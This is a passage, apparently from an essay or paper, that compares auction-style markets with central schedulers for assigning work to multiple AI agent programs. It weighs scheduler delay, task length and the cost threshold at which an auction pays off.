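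A large number of programs also causes delay for a central scheduler. A hundred programs with 40,000 tokens each hold four million tokens, four times as much as the largest model in Xu and colleagues' tests can read at once. Bidders in a market can all read at the same time. A scheduler can reduce the delay by considering only a few likely candidates, but it may then overlook a program whose usefulness isn't obvious from its past record.

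The length of the task has mixed effects. Hayek thought that economic problems arise only when something changes, and plans have more time to go out of date during a long task. BAMAS fixes its plan at the start, so it suits short questions. MeterRouter revises its plan after every agent, but Xu and colleagues tested it with at most six agents, on questions that a computer could mark immediately. In a repair with 200 steps, such a scheduler would have to learn 200 decisions from one score.

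A market can put a price on each intermediate result, which should help with long tasks if the next buyer can tell good work from bad. But buyers shade their bids, so each further sale in the chain reduces what the first programs earn. Long tasks therefore suit a market best when they divide into a few large pieces that are easy to check, with a scheduler or a single model working inside each piece.

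The last condition is that each transaction must be large enough to justify an auction. If an auction costs *c* credits more than a scheduler's decision, and choosing a better program raises the value of the work by a fraction *g* on average, the auction is worthwhile only when the work is worth more than *c*/*g*. At one credit per 1,000 tokens, an auction in which five programs each read 5,000 tokens costs 25 credits. If it raises the value by 10 per cent, the work must be worth more than 250 credits, so a 100-credit repair wouldn't justify an auction. Fixed bids might cut the cost to one credit. If they also cut the gain to 2 per cent, because they contain less information about the task, the threshold would be 50 credits. The market could then sell the whole repair, but not individual steps worth less than that.
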